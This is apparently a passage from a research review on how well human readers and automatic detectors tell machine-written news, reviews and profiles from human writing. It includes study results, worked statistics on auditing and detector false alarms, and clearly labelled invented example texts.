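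The choice of readers can matter more than the kind of text. The experts whom Russell and colleagues recruited caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles, but readers with little experience of language models scored close to chance on the same articles. The British adults in Meng and colleagues' study caught 36% of o1's reviews, and the gap between their score and the experts' is not enough to show that articles are far easier to judge.

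Researchers usually take the human texts from an existing collection, so these texts are easy to overlook. Frank and colleagues' American readers mistook 27% of human news for machine-written text, and Kovács's readers mistook 47% of human restaurant reviews. Perhaps people recognise human news more easily, but Frank and colleagues took theirs from a major national news organisation, and readers might have misjudged short police reports more often. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, cites a Japanese survey in which participants recognised only 31.5% of the human-written texts.

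### The same readers on posts and comments

Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested the same readers on short texts and social media comments, using GPT-3.5 for both. The analysis covered 187 Americans aged 18 to 34. Each person judged 96 short texts one at a time, half of them human-written. After some of the texts, two comments on the same topic appeared side by side, and the reader had to pick the human one. Readers were 57% accurate on the texts and 78% accurate on the comments.

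The texts that Chein and colleagues call news stories averaged only about 50 words. The human-written ones were mostly Facebook and X posts by news organisations and scientific journals, with some from popular blogs. One prompt for a machine version asked for a 30-word headline about heart disease. The 57% score therefore comes from headlines and short posts, and may not apply to full articles.

Part of the 21-point gap comes from showing the comments in pairs. If a reader's accuracy on pairs is 78%, then

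d′ = √2 × z(78%) = 1.41 × 0.77 ≈ 1.09,

and the same reader's accuracy on single comments would be

Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.55) ≈ 71%.

On this estimate, the format explains about seven of the 21 points, leaving 14 to explain.

This calculation makes the usual assumptions that readers have no bias, that the bell curves are equally wide and that sensitivity is the same in both tasks. It also uses the group's average instead of each reader's own score, which adds a small error. The most doubtful assumption is that a reader's impressions of the two comments vary independently. Both comments are about the same topic, so a topic that makes one seem mechanical may do the same to the other, and comparing them cancels out that shared effect. If the correlation between the impressions is r, accuracy on pairs is Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r))). With r = 0.5, the 78% on pairs corresponds to only 65% on single comments, and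 the format explains 13 of the 21 points. Gambetti and Han's readers likewise did better when both reviews described the same restaurant.

The rest of the gap may come from the informality of comments, which would suggest that reviews are easier to judge than news. But the human and machine comments also differed in that people were replying to real posts, while GPT-3.5 was replying to posts it had written itself. Chein and colleagues also intervened as little as possible in the machine texts so that they would be easy to distinguish. Instructing the model to imitate real commenters might have removed the advantage, as similar instructions did for restaurant reviews in Kovács's experiment.

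The study's most useful comparison is between two kinds of single text. Readers were 60% accurate on general-interest posts (d′ = 0.54) and 54% accurate on science posts (d′ = 0.21). The readers, model and task were the same, so they cannot explain the gap. Chein and colleagues suspect that people judge familiar subjects better.

They report that the difference is far too large to be due to chance (t = 8.19), but their test only accounts for the choice of readers. It shows that other young Americans would probably do better on these general-interest posts than on these science posts. The gap is less certain to hold for new posts, because there were only 30 general-interest and 18 science posts by human writers. If accuracy varies from post to post with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the choice of posts gives the gap a standard error of about three points, so the true difference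 could be anywhere from zero to 12 points.

### Why one domain might be harder

News may be harder to judge because its articles share an edited style, but this is conjecture. Testing it would require showing readers the same human-written texts before and after editing, which none of the experiments on news did.

There is some indirect evidence that news is hard to judge because readers can't check its facts. Bogaert and colleagues' readers did better when the model lacked information about recent events, and Dugan and colleagues' players could check the steps of a recipe against its ingredients. Visible errors can evidently help people spot machine-written text. But nobody has tested whether readers would recognise more machine-written news if they could look up the facts.

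Reviews might be easier to judge because they describe personal experience in informal language. The comments in Chein and colleagues' study fit this idea, but other personal writing does not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or a machine, with only 50% to 52% accuracy. According to Milička and colleagues, these texts were job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles, and the readers relied on some features that did not indicate who had written them. Readers who take a personal tone as proof of a human writer will be wrong when a model has learned to sound personal.

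Shoppers may also know the kind of product under review, which could help them spot machine-written reviews. The gap between general-interest and science posts is a reason to consider this explanation, but familiarity with a field did not help most of the professionals in the studies that Ramos reviewed. No experiment has compared how well people judge reviews of products they own with how well they judge other reviews.

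Reviews are short, which should make them harder to judge, but the evidence on this is mixed. In Chein and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each additional word in a machine-generated post. The gain must level off, because at that rate everyone would judge any 200-word text correctly. Readers were no better at recognising GPT-3's news articles when the articles were longer.

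### Detectors disagree about which domain is harder

Researchers can test a detection program on thousands of texts, so chance matters less than in experiments with people. In AuTexTification, programs had more trouble with news than with reviews. *The CLIN33 Shared Task on the Detection of Text* (Fivez, Daelemans and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs in a later contest had more trouble with reviews than with news. Four teams built programs to detect text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the organisers tested the programs on 400 news articles and 400 reviews in each language, half of them human-written.

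| Language | Accuracy on news | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87–99% | 63–82% |
| Dutch | 90–97% | 70–80% |

The prompts might explain the lower scores on reviews. For news, Fivez and colleagues gave the models a headline, but for reviews they also gave examples of real customers' style. One of the resulting reviews begins, "I scooped up this desk cause it looked snazzy". Shortness doesn't explain the lower scores, since the organisers chose human reviews of 200 to 400 words.

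One of the teams also found that the first and last thirds of machine-written Dutch news articles were much more alike than those of human-written ones, with an average similarity of 0.40 against 0.16. Reporters apparently kept adding details towards the end, while the models repeated themselves. The judges and programs in AuTexTification saw at most about 100 tokens of each article, too little to reveal such a pattern. This may be one reason the two contests disagree.

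Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa, on the same texts. The human-written texts included 300 news articles of about 460 words and 200 Amazon reviews of about 80 words. Four models from 2025 and earlier wrote versions of each. The accuracies below are averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's error rates.

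| Detector | News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| OriginalityAI | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| GPTZero | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| RoBERTa | 56% | 68% |

The three commercial detectors were slightly better on news, but RoBERTa was much better on reviews. It wrongly flagged 78% of the human news articles and 31% of the human reviews. Its developers had trained it on text from GPT-2, so it may have learned signs that no longer separate human news from machine-written news. Jabarian and Imas used the test texts themselves to set each detector's cut-off for each kind of text, so all four scores are somewhat too high. Even so, whether news or reviews were harder to judge depended on the detector, since all four were tested on the same texts.

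*C-HAT-Bench* is better controlled. Six models produced Chinese texts in five domains from the same kinds of instructions, and the human texts averaged about 1,250 characters in every domain. Overall, news and literature were harder to judge than law, but this did not hold for every detector. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors, averaged over texts that a model wrote almost entirely and texts that it only partly wrote or revised.

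| Detector | Law | Encyclopedia | Questions and answers | News | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Binoculars | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

News was the hardest domain for Binoculars and the easiest for BLOOMZ-3B. SpecDetect and Binoculars measure how predictable a text is to a language model, while the other two detectors learned from labelled examples. The researchers suggest that the fixed vocabulary and structure of legal writing make signs of machine writing stand out. If so, a shared style does not always make machine-written text harder to detect, at least for software, which weakens the argument that news is hard to judge because of its house style. The collection contains no reviews.

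A detection program's training also affects how much the domain matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) finds that when a program has trained on similar material, changing the domain matters less than changing the model that wrote the text. When both the domain and the model were new to the program, its average macro-F1 ranged from 43.3% on one collection to 81.1% on another.

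Kirichenko's study shows how the choice of human texts can distort such comparisons. It covers 803 Russian texts that people published before 2022 and 1,079 written by four language models. The human and machine texts came from different sources, so a program given only the source of each text achieved a median AUROC of 1.0. A program that used 22 features of style did no better, with 0.997. A detector can therefore score well on such a collection by recognising where the texts came from.

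Kirichenko also sorted most of the human texts by how strictly their publishers regulated the writing, since strict rules might make people's writing look more machine-like. The style-based program typically flagged 6.6% of the scientific texts as machine-written, but only 1.3% of the news. The scientific texts were the only ones under the strictest rules, so either the rules or the genre could explain the difference. The rate for news also varied by source, from zero for two sources to 3.3% for the third. None of the machine texts were news, so the study cannot show how hard machine-written news is to detect.

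In another part of the study, the effect of a prompt depended on how the texts were judged. The same models wrote about the same subjects with different instructions. When asked to avoid typical signs of machine writing, they produced texts that looked less machine-like by three measures but more machine-like to a language model acting as a judge.

Text that is hard for one detector may be easy for a later one, so differences between kinds of text may shrink as detectors improve. Desai and colleagues gave 72 language models the same 860 documents and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate, GPT-5.2 was 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94%.

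### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would show the same people both news and product reviews and ask them, one text at a time, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The question should avoid the word "fake", which readers may take to mean dishonest. Several current models would write both kinds of text from equally detailed facts, with equally strong instructions to imitate human writers. The researchers would match the texts' lengths and clean up their formatting in the same way.

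The human texts should date from before modern chatbots and come from many newspapers and many kinds of product. Researchers should draw them at random. Milička and colleagues did something similar, giving each reader 17 random pairs from a set of 672. Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between domains with GPT-3, but neither they nor Dugan and colleagues included reviews. Many of Wang and colleagues' results came from a single reader.

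Researchers could then analyse every answer with one equation:

z(P) = α + β × machine + γ × news + δ × machine × news + reader + text.

P is the probability that the reader answers "machine". The variable "machine" is 1 for machine-generated texts and 0 for human ones, and "news" is 1 for news and 0 for reviews. Sensitivity is β for reviews and β + δ for news, so δ is the difference the experiment needs to measure. If δ is clearly negative, news is harder. The term γ captures whether readers are more or less ready to call human-written news machine-written than human-written reviews. The last two terms allow for some readers being more suspicious than others and some texts seeming more mechanical. The model treats the readers and texts as random samples so that the conclusion can apply to other readers and texts.

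The number of texts matters as much as the number of readers. If accuracy varies between texts with a standard deviation of 15 points, then with 20 texts per domain, the difference between domains has a standard error of 15 × √(2/20), or 4.7 points. Adding readers cannot reduce that error. With 220 texts per domain and 20 judgements of each, an experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points. That takes 8,800 judgements, or 220 people reading 40 texts each. Meng and colleagues collected more than that on reviews alone.

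Matching the lengths of the news articles and reviews would show whether domain matters apart from length. Real reviews are often short, so a second version with natural lengths would better predict how well shoppers and news readers do in practice. If the domains do differ, researchers could investigate why by having editors rewrite some of the human and machine reviews in a single house style. If readers then did as badly on the edited reviews as on the news, the shared style of news would be a much more convincing explanation.

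## Do generic and concrete details give the writer away?

Concrete details are at best a weak clue to who wrote a text, because a language model can produce them as easily as a person can. Some of the men in AuTexTification did think that machine-generated reviews were generic and human ones concrete, and Wang and colleagues' experts listed concreteness first among the differences they noticed. But when the researchers had the models write more specifically and with more variety, the same experts did much worse at telling the texts apart.

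Readers can miss a real difference between machine and human texts, or notice a feature that is uninformative or misleading. A clue helps only if it is more common in texts from one source than the other. If 60% of machine reviews and 40% of human reviews contain no concrete details, a reader who relies on that alone will be right 60% of the time. If the percentages are equal, the reader will do no better than guessing, even if generic wording seems machine-like.

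### How to measure concreteness

One method measures the concreteness of a text by averaging ratings of its individual words. Psychologists collected these ratings by asking large numbers of people to score words on a scale from abstract to concrete. "Kettle" scores high because people can see and touch a kettle, while "quality" scores low.

A word can be concrete without being specific. "Object", "kettle" and the name of a particular kettle model all refer to things people can touch, but each term is more specific than the one before. Some programs score a word's specificity by its place in a hierarchy that runs from broad categories to narrow ones. Others learn to score whole sentences from examples that people have rated as general or specific.

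The simplest method is to count details. Wang and colleagues' experts mentioned numbers, dates, references and the names of people, institutions and places. *Improving trust in online reviews*, a machine-learning study, uses the presence of names as one of its measures, along with emotional tone and ease of reading. A simple rule gives one point for each different name, place, number, date or quotation:

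density = 100 × points / words.

Here are two invented reviews of a kettle, each 40 words long. The first is generic:

> This kettle is a great addition to any kitchen. It heats water quickly, looks stylish and feels well made. The handle is comfortable and the lid closes securely. I use it every day and would happily recommend it to anyone.

The second is concrete:

> I bought the 1.7-litre Orvane in March. It boils two mugs in 95 seconds, but the lid hinge cracked after six weeks. Orvane sent a new lid from Leeds in four days. The handle still gets very hot near the switch.

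The generic review scores zero. The concrete one gets eight points for the brand, the month, the city and five numbers, a density of 20 per 100 words. The rule is crude because it gives no points for the hot handle, which may be the most useful fact in the review. Word ratings have the opposite problem, because they would give the generic review some credit for "kettle", "handle" and "lid" even though that review could describe almost any kettle.

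The same contrast is possible in news. The next two paragraphs are also invented and 40 words long:

> Local officials have approved a new cycle route through the town centre. Supporters believe the scheme will improve safety and reduce traffic congestion, while some residents have raised concerns about parking. Work should begin soon, and further details will follow.

> Councillors in Marlow Heath voted 14 to 9 on Tuesday for a £2.3 million cycle route along Station Road. "We're losing 41 parking spaces and nobody asked us," said Denise Pratt, who runs a bakery. Work starts on 6 May.

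| Text | Points | Density per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Generic review | 0 | 0 |
| Concrete review | 8 | 20 |
| Generic news | 0 | 0 |
| Concrete news | 10 | 25 |

The meeting in the second news paragraph never happened and Denise Pratt does not exist, though the paragraph reads as if a reporter had been there. A language model can write either version, because it has learned from many real surnames, sums of money and complaints and can make up plausible ones. The density score measures how many specific claims a text makes, not whether they are true.

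People invent details too. Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit* quotes one of the 400 hotel reviews that people made up for Ott and colleagues' experiment. The reviewer describes needing more glasses for the family and getting them from the front desk in under ten minutes.

### What differs in the texts

The experts in Wang and colleagues' study described five differences between human and machine texts. Human texts contained more specific details and more regional, cultural and religious nuance. They also varied more in length, structure, style and mood, while machine texts tended to follow a formula and stay neutral or positive. Machine texts used more bullet points and other formatting, although human texts may have lost their formatting when the researchers collected and converted them. Machine texts in languages other than English sometimes included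 words from another language.

These are the experts' own summaries. The researchers did not use software to measure the differences, so the list doesn't show how many more names or numbers the human texts contained. The study also included no product reviews, so the list isn't direct evidence about them.

In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023) compared ChatGPT's text with human text, using 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines. ChatGPT's text was more analytic, emotional and descriptive, and harder to read. Automatic classification was right 66% to 86% of the time. The same differences appeared in the reviews and the headlines, so the results give no reason to think that only reviews contain useful clues, though headlines may be a poor guide to full articles.

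The measure of descriptiveness was based on adjectives, so text can be more descriptive without being more concrete. For example, "A charming, elegant and wonderfully comfortable room" is more descriptive by this measure than "Room 12 faces the car park", but less concrete. Machine text can therefore be both more descriptive and more generic, which would reconcile this result with what the experts noticed.

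### What readers say they notice

Some readers judge a text by what they think a machine could write. Clark and colleagues found 28% of the points in readers' explanations concerned what machines can or cannot do. One reader thought a person must have written GPT-3's story about a pirate because the pirate wanted to be home with his wife and son. The reader believed a machine would not understand such a personal description, but GPT-3 did not need to understand it to write it.

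The three practice texts raised accuracy by only five percentage points, but they changed what readers noticed. The share of the reasons readers gave that concerned content doubled from 25% to 50%, and fewer concerned spelling, style or the limits of machines.

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024) lets us compare readers' reasons with the texts unusually well. The human texts were people's explanations of whether they would accept an offer on a used car. ChatGPT answered the same question, and a second program reworded its answers. Forty-two students, most of them in computer science, judged ten texts of each kind and were right 76% of the time. They caught 73% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 21% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

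Afterwards, the students explained how they had decided:

| Reason | Students who gave it, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Structure, including length, tone and readability | 32 |
| Vocabulary | 32 |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | 22 |
| Reference to past experience | 15 |
| How the writer justified the answer | 12 |
| Personal information | 8 |
| Gut feeling | 6 |
| Emotion | 5 |

The students who mentioned mistakes tended to take them as a sign of a human writer. But a grammar checker found 10 mistakes in the human texts and 13 in the machine ones, so anyone who relied on the number of mistakes would have done slightly worse than by guessing. Some students may have relied on the kind of mistake instead, which a count doesn't show.

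Vocabulary was a much better clue. Many students associated formal, technical or uncommon words with a machine, and the machine texts were far harder to read. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the human texts scored from 63 to 91 and the machine texts from 18 to 61. A reader who labelled the ten hardest texts as machine-written would have judged all 20 correctly.

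That gap may not exist elsewhere, because the researchers had set the second program to write at university level. The students had also read every text once, to rate its quality, before they judged who wrote it. Lebrun and colleagues do not report whether students who mentioned vocabulary scored higher than the others, so the link between that clue and the high accuracy is plausible but unproven.

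### Clues that mislead

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) contains the most thorough comparison of clues and answers. It reports the experiments in which readers of self-descriptions scored only 50% to 52%. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) says the human profiles came from the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru.com.

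Paying readers for correct answers did not help, and neither did immediate feedback, which left readers of professional profiles at 51.2% accuracy. Feedback did help the Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment. The professional profiles may have contained too few reliable clues to learn from.

The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, so they were not guessing at random. Of the explanations they gave for their answers, 40% referred to content, 28% to grammar and 24% to tone. Many readers took family life, personal experience or warm language as signs of a human writer.

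To find out which clues were valid, Jakesch and colleagues asked another 1,300 people to mark profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. The last column below shows how accurate readers would be if they relied on each feature alone as a sign of machine writing.

| Feature | Marked in machine profiles | Marked in human profiles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
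| Nonsense | 13.6% | 9.6% | 52.0% |
| Repetition | 12.7% | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Grammar problems | 14.8% | 19.6% | 47.6% |

The researchers then compared these and other features with the answers in the main experiments. Repetitive profiles had 47% higher odds of being machine-generated, but the odds that readers would call them machine-generated were only 8% higher. Grammar problems made readers slightly more likely to answer "machine", although they were more common in human profiles. Readers also associated long words and unusual word pairs with machines, but these too were more common in human writing.

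Readers were also more likely to think a person had written a profile if it used the first person, mentioned family or focused on past events, but none of these features was significantly more common in the human-written profiles. A concrete personal detail can therefore persuade readers that a person wrote the text even when it isn't evidence of that.

Jakesch and colleagues calculate that readers could have reached 58.8% if they had relied only on nonsense and repetition. That figure is probably too high for one person, because it combines the marks of two or three people per profile. In the table, the gaps for nonsense and repetition add up to 9.6 percentage points, so a reader who answered "machine" whenever either one appeared would probably be right no more than about 55% of the time. The misleading clues certainly did harm, but most readers would have stayed close to chance even if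 they had used the valid ones perfectly.

Shared mistakes are also easy to exploit. In three further experiments, the researchers used programs trained on readers' earlier answers to select machine-written profiles that people would find especially human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. This corresponds to a d′ of about −0.36, lower than the −0.28 for GPT-4's disguised restaurant reviews.

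### What experienced readers look for

The experts recruited by Russell and colleagues succeeded using different clues. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, quotations in 22%, names and titles in 12% and factual accuracy in only 7%.

The experts also used familiar clues more precisely. Inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. Inexperienced readers also took correct grammar as a sign of a person and a neutral tone as a sign of a machine, so they flagged many human articles that had a neutral tone. Vocabulary still misled the experts at times. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the writer had used a word they associated with AI.

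These readers cared less about whether an article had names and quotations than about what they were like. They became suspicious when everyone quoted spoke in the same polished style, or when the names were ones that models often invent. "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only one of the five experts noticed this pattern. If no human article had contained either name, a reader using this clue alone would have been right about 82% of the time when telling GPT-4o's articles from human ones, and 85% of the time with Claude's.

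The clue did not last, because o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. The experts' majority vote missed only one o1-pro article, which was about the search for an undiscovered planet. It named four astronomers, quoted three of them and gave the diameter of a telescope's mirror, so it would score well for concreteness by the counting rule. The three experts who focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure did not find enough evidence in them to call the article machine-generated.

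### A preference with no clear cause

Readers may also respond to something that researchers have not measured. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work and gave them access to a chatbot. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detector would analyse their work. In 1,999 comparisons between a warned writer's piece and an unwarned writer's, 251 judges chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

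The judges' answers could not be scored as right or wrong in the usual way, since both groups had the same chatbot and most writers copied much of its text. Tabach compared the groups' vocabulary variety, sentence length, and use of first-person words, contractions and cautious words such as "perhaps". None of these explained the preference. But with so few writers, Tabach could not test the differences statistically, and he did not measure concreteness. The warned writers may have included more personal or specific details that do not show up in the results.

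The preference for warned writers is also less certain than it looks. Tabach's calculation treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 pieces. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those pieces, the preference falls to 52.1%. If about 1,800 comparisons remain, guessing alone would produce a preference at least that strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

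Those two pieces had many contractions, personal phrases and sentences of varied length. The judges may have recognised them as human writing, but two pieces by one person are too few to show which features the judges noticed.

### When models write with more detail

Generic writing would be a useful clue, even for readers who had to learn it, if it were a lasting limitation of language models. Wang and colleagues tested whether it was by asking their experts to write new instructions that addressed the differences they had found. The same models then produced new texts meant to be more specific and varied, and the same experts judged them.

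Accuracy fell from an average of 87.6% on the original 16 datasets to 72.5% on the 13 that the researchers retested. It fell on all 13, so leaving out three datasets does not fully explain the drop. Most of the tests used pairs of texts, and for single texts the equivalent fall would be from about 79% to 66%. The experts still did better than most ordinary readers but lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing.

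Other readers' accuracy might have fallen further, because these experts knew what to look for and had written the new instructions themselves, which should have made the results easier for them to recognise. Nineteen of the 26 automatic detectors that the researchers tried also became less accurate.

The researchers changed several features at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall came from added detail. The difference in concreteness seems to have been one of the easier ones to reduce. The new Kazakh encyclopedia entries contained more names and dates but still lacked cultural nuance. Some of the new Arabic tweets had irrelevant hashtags or were oddly cheerful, and the essays and academic reviews kept their formulaic structure. In a survey covering six of the datasets, the experts thought the new texts had at least partly closed the gap in about half of cases.

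Looking for generic wording therefore works best on text from people who don't try to hide their use of a model. Concrete details in machine-written text can also come from a real source, as they did in GPT-4's restaurant reviews.

Jakesch and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately make machine text recognisable. Hancock, a co-author, compares this to giving AI an accent. Such a clue could last longer than generic wording, but only while developers kept it and users did not remove it.

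### Details that a reader can check

Concrete details are more useful to a reader who knows whether they are right. Suppose a model invents the details in a kettle review, and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. A review with eight details then has a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of containing at least one error, while a review without details has no such errors to find. Someone who owns the kettle might therefore catch a concrete machine-written review more easily than a generic one.

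How much a factual error helps readers spot machine text depends on how often human writers make the same kind of mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that 34% of machine reviews and 10% of human ones contained a factual error. An owner of the product who noticed every error and relied on nothing else would be right 62% of the time. A shopper who noticed only one error in ten would be right 51% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

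Russell and colleagues' experts occasionally used facts in this way. One noticed that a GPT-4o article gave "quad axel" as another name for a backflip, an error that someone who knew nothing about figure skating could easily have missed. But the articles covered many subjects, and the researchers did not check their accuracy.

Readers may be able to check more in a news story than in a review, at least outside an experiment. A reader who doubts the story about the cycle route can look for the vote in the council's records. A shopper can look up a kettle's capacity, but the personal details that make a review seem human are often the hardest to verify. The shopper usually can't find out, for example, whether a stranger's lid hinge cracked after six weeks.

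## Can human judgement be relied on to audit generated text?

Ordinary readers cannot reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. When machine-generated text is rare, most of the items they flag are human-written, and the number they flag is almost useless for estimating how common machine-generated text is. Selected experts and the best automatic detectors do far better, but their mistakes still matter when each one means a real person is wrongly accused. People are more useful for checking whether a story is true or whether a reviewer bought the product, but they need evidence from outside the text to do this.

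### What different audits need from a reader

A marketplace that removes suspicious reviews has to judge them one by one. It needs readers with a very low false alarm rate, because each false alarm means removing a real customer's review.

A researcher estimating what share of all reviews is machine-generated can tolerate more mistakes, since a formula can correct for them. The correction works only if the researcher knows the readers' detection and false alarm rates on the same kind of text, and the two rates are far apart.

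To check a story for errors, an editor needs time, subject knowledge and access to sources, but doesn't need to know who wrote it.

### Flagging single items

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 product reviews, of which 100 are machine-generated, and its moderators judge them as accurately as the British adults in the experiment by Meng and colleagues. Those adults caught 35.8% of the machine-generated reviews and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the human-written ones. The moderators would therefore flag about 36 machine-generated reviews and 308 human-written ones. Only about 10% of the flagged reviews would be machine-generated, roughly the same share as in the whole collection. Deleting every flagged review would remove about a third of the human-written reviews, and 9.8% of those left on the site would still be machine-generated.

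The same calculation works for any judge:

odds that a flagged item is machine-generated = odds before the audit × (detection rate / false alarm rate).

Here the odds before the audit are 1 to 9. For these readers the ratio of the two rates is only 1.05, so a flag barely changes the odds. The ratio would have to be 9 for a flag to be right half the time.

Even good judges make many false accusations when machine-generated text is rare. The five freelance experts who judged magazine and newspaper articles caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. If 10% of articles were machine-generated, about 76% of an individual expert's flags would be right, and the other 24% would be on articles written by people.

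### Estimating how much is machine-generated

The share of items that readers flag includes both correct flags and false alarms. If p is the share of machine-generated items, then

flag rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

With the rates from Meng and colleagues, the denominator is 0.358 − 0.342 = 0.016, and dividing by it multiplies any sampling error by about 60. These readers would flag 34.2% of a collection with no machine-generated reviews and 35.8% of one made up entirely of them, so the expected flag rate varies by only 1.6 percentage points across all possible values of p. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, chance alone gives the flag rate a standard error of 1.5 points, which becomes 94 points in the estimate of p. If the readers flagged 36% of the sample, the formula would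 give a machine-generated share of 113%. Reducing the estimate's margin of error to five points would take about 1.35 million reviews.

Even that assumes the auditor knows both rates exactly. Meng and colleagues calculated each rate from 7,200 judgements, so the difference between them, which is the denominator, has a margin of error of about 1.6 points and could be almost zero. They also used only 25 reviews of each kind, which makes the difference even less certain.

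The readers who judged early generators for Gârbacea and colleagues could have given a usable estimate of how much of a collection was machine-generated. Their detection rate of 54.3% was 33 points above their false alarm rate, so correcting for their mistakes only triples the sampling error. With 1,000 reviews, the margin would be about eight points, enough to tell a collection that is 10% machine-generated from one that is 30%. But the rates used in the correction have to match the texts being audited. If an auditor applied these older rates to readers who performed like those of Meng and colleagues, a collection that was 10% machine-generated would appear to be 40%.

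The correction works much better with software. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used it on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimated the false alarm rates of two detectors partly from pages that predate modern chatbots, and the detection rates from collections of labelled texts. They allowed the false alarm rates to vary with a page's language, length and type of website, which matters because a single pair of rates can be badly wrong for part of a collection. One detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of machine-generated text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages.

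Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4% that allows for uncertainty about the detectors' errors. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on American government sites. These estimates work well for collections of pages but do not identify which pages a machine wrote.

### Why voting helps less than expected

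If one reader is unreliable, an auditor might ask five and take the majority answer. In the experiment by Gârbacea and colleagues, individual readers were right 66.6% of the time and the majority was right 72.6% of the time. The majority would have been right 79% of the time if readers had made mistakes independently and found every review equally hard.

Response bias explains about half of the shortfall. Taking a majority vote among independent readers would raise accuracy from 79% to 93% on human-written reviews, but only from 54% to 58% on machine-generated ones. Average accuracy after voting would be 76%.

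The rest probably comes from shared errors. Some reviews mislead most people, and asking more people about them doesn't help. Suppose half the reviews are easy and half are hard, and each reader has a 90% chance of judging an easy one correctly and a 43% chance with a hard one. The average reader would be right 66.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five readers would be right only 68% of the time. A majority vote of thousands would be right 50% of the time, worse than a single reader, because it would get every easy review right and every hard one wrong.

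Voting would help even less with readers like those in the study by Meng and colleagues. If readers' errors were independent, a majority vote of five would catch 25% of machine-generated reviews and wrongly flag 22% of human ones. Larger panels would flag fewer reviews of both kinds, and eventually none, because most readers tend to judge both kinds as human.

The freelance experts gained much more from voting because they made different errors. As a panel, they missed only one machine-generated article and flagged none of the 150 human-written ones. But 150 articles is a small sample, so the panel's actual false alarm rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, if 10% of articles were machine-generated, about 15% of the articles the panel flagged would be human-written.

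Combining detectors has the same limits. Visokay and colleagues tested the commercial Pangram detector and an open version of it, but decided that their errors were too similar to treat their results as independent.

### How accurate are automatic detectors?

Jabarian and Imas measured both kinds of error for several detectors. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the false alarm rate. The second is the share of machine-generated texts that the detector missed, averaged over the four models that wrote them.

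| Kind of text | Average human text | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |
| News | 460 words | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% | 0.8% / 0.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 0.4% |

The next table applies the Amazon rates to the marketplace with 100 machine-generated reviews among 1,000. The percentages come from the unrounded numbers.

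| Judge | Machine reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | 36 | 308 | 10% |
| GPTZero | 97 | 21 | 82% |
| OriginalityAI | 99 | 15 | 87% |
| Pangram | 100 | 5 | 96% |

The detectors would do much better than the moderators, but these figures are optimistic. Jabarian and Imas tested only 200 human-written Amazon reviews, so Pangram's false alarm rate of 0.5% amounts to one review. The true rate could be as high as 2.8%, in which case there would be about 25 false accusations in the marketplace and only 80% of flags would be correct.

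Real product reviews are also often shorter than the ones in the test. They averaged 30 words in the sample that Meng and colleagues analysed. Pangram's false alarm rate on Amazon reviews of fewer than 50 words was 1.9%, and GPTZero's was 3.0%. OriginalityAI gave no score for some texts that short.

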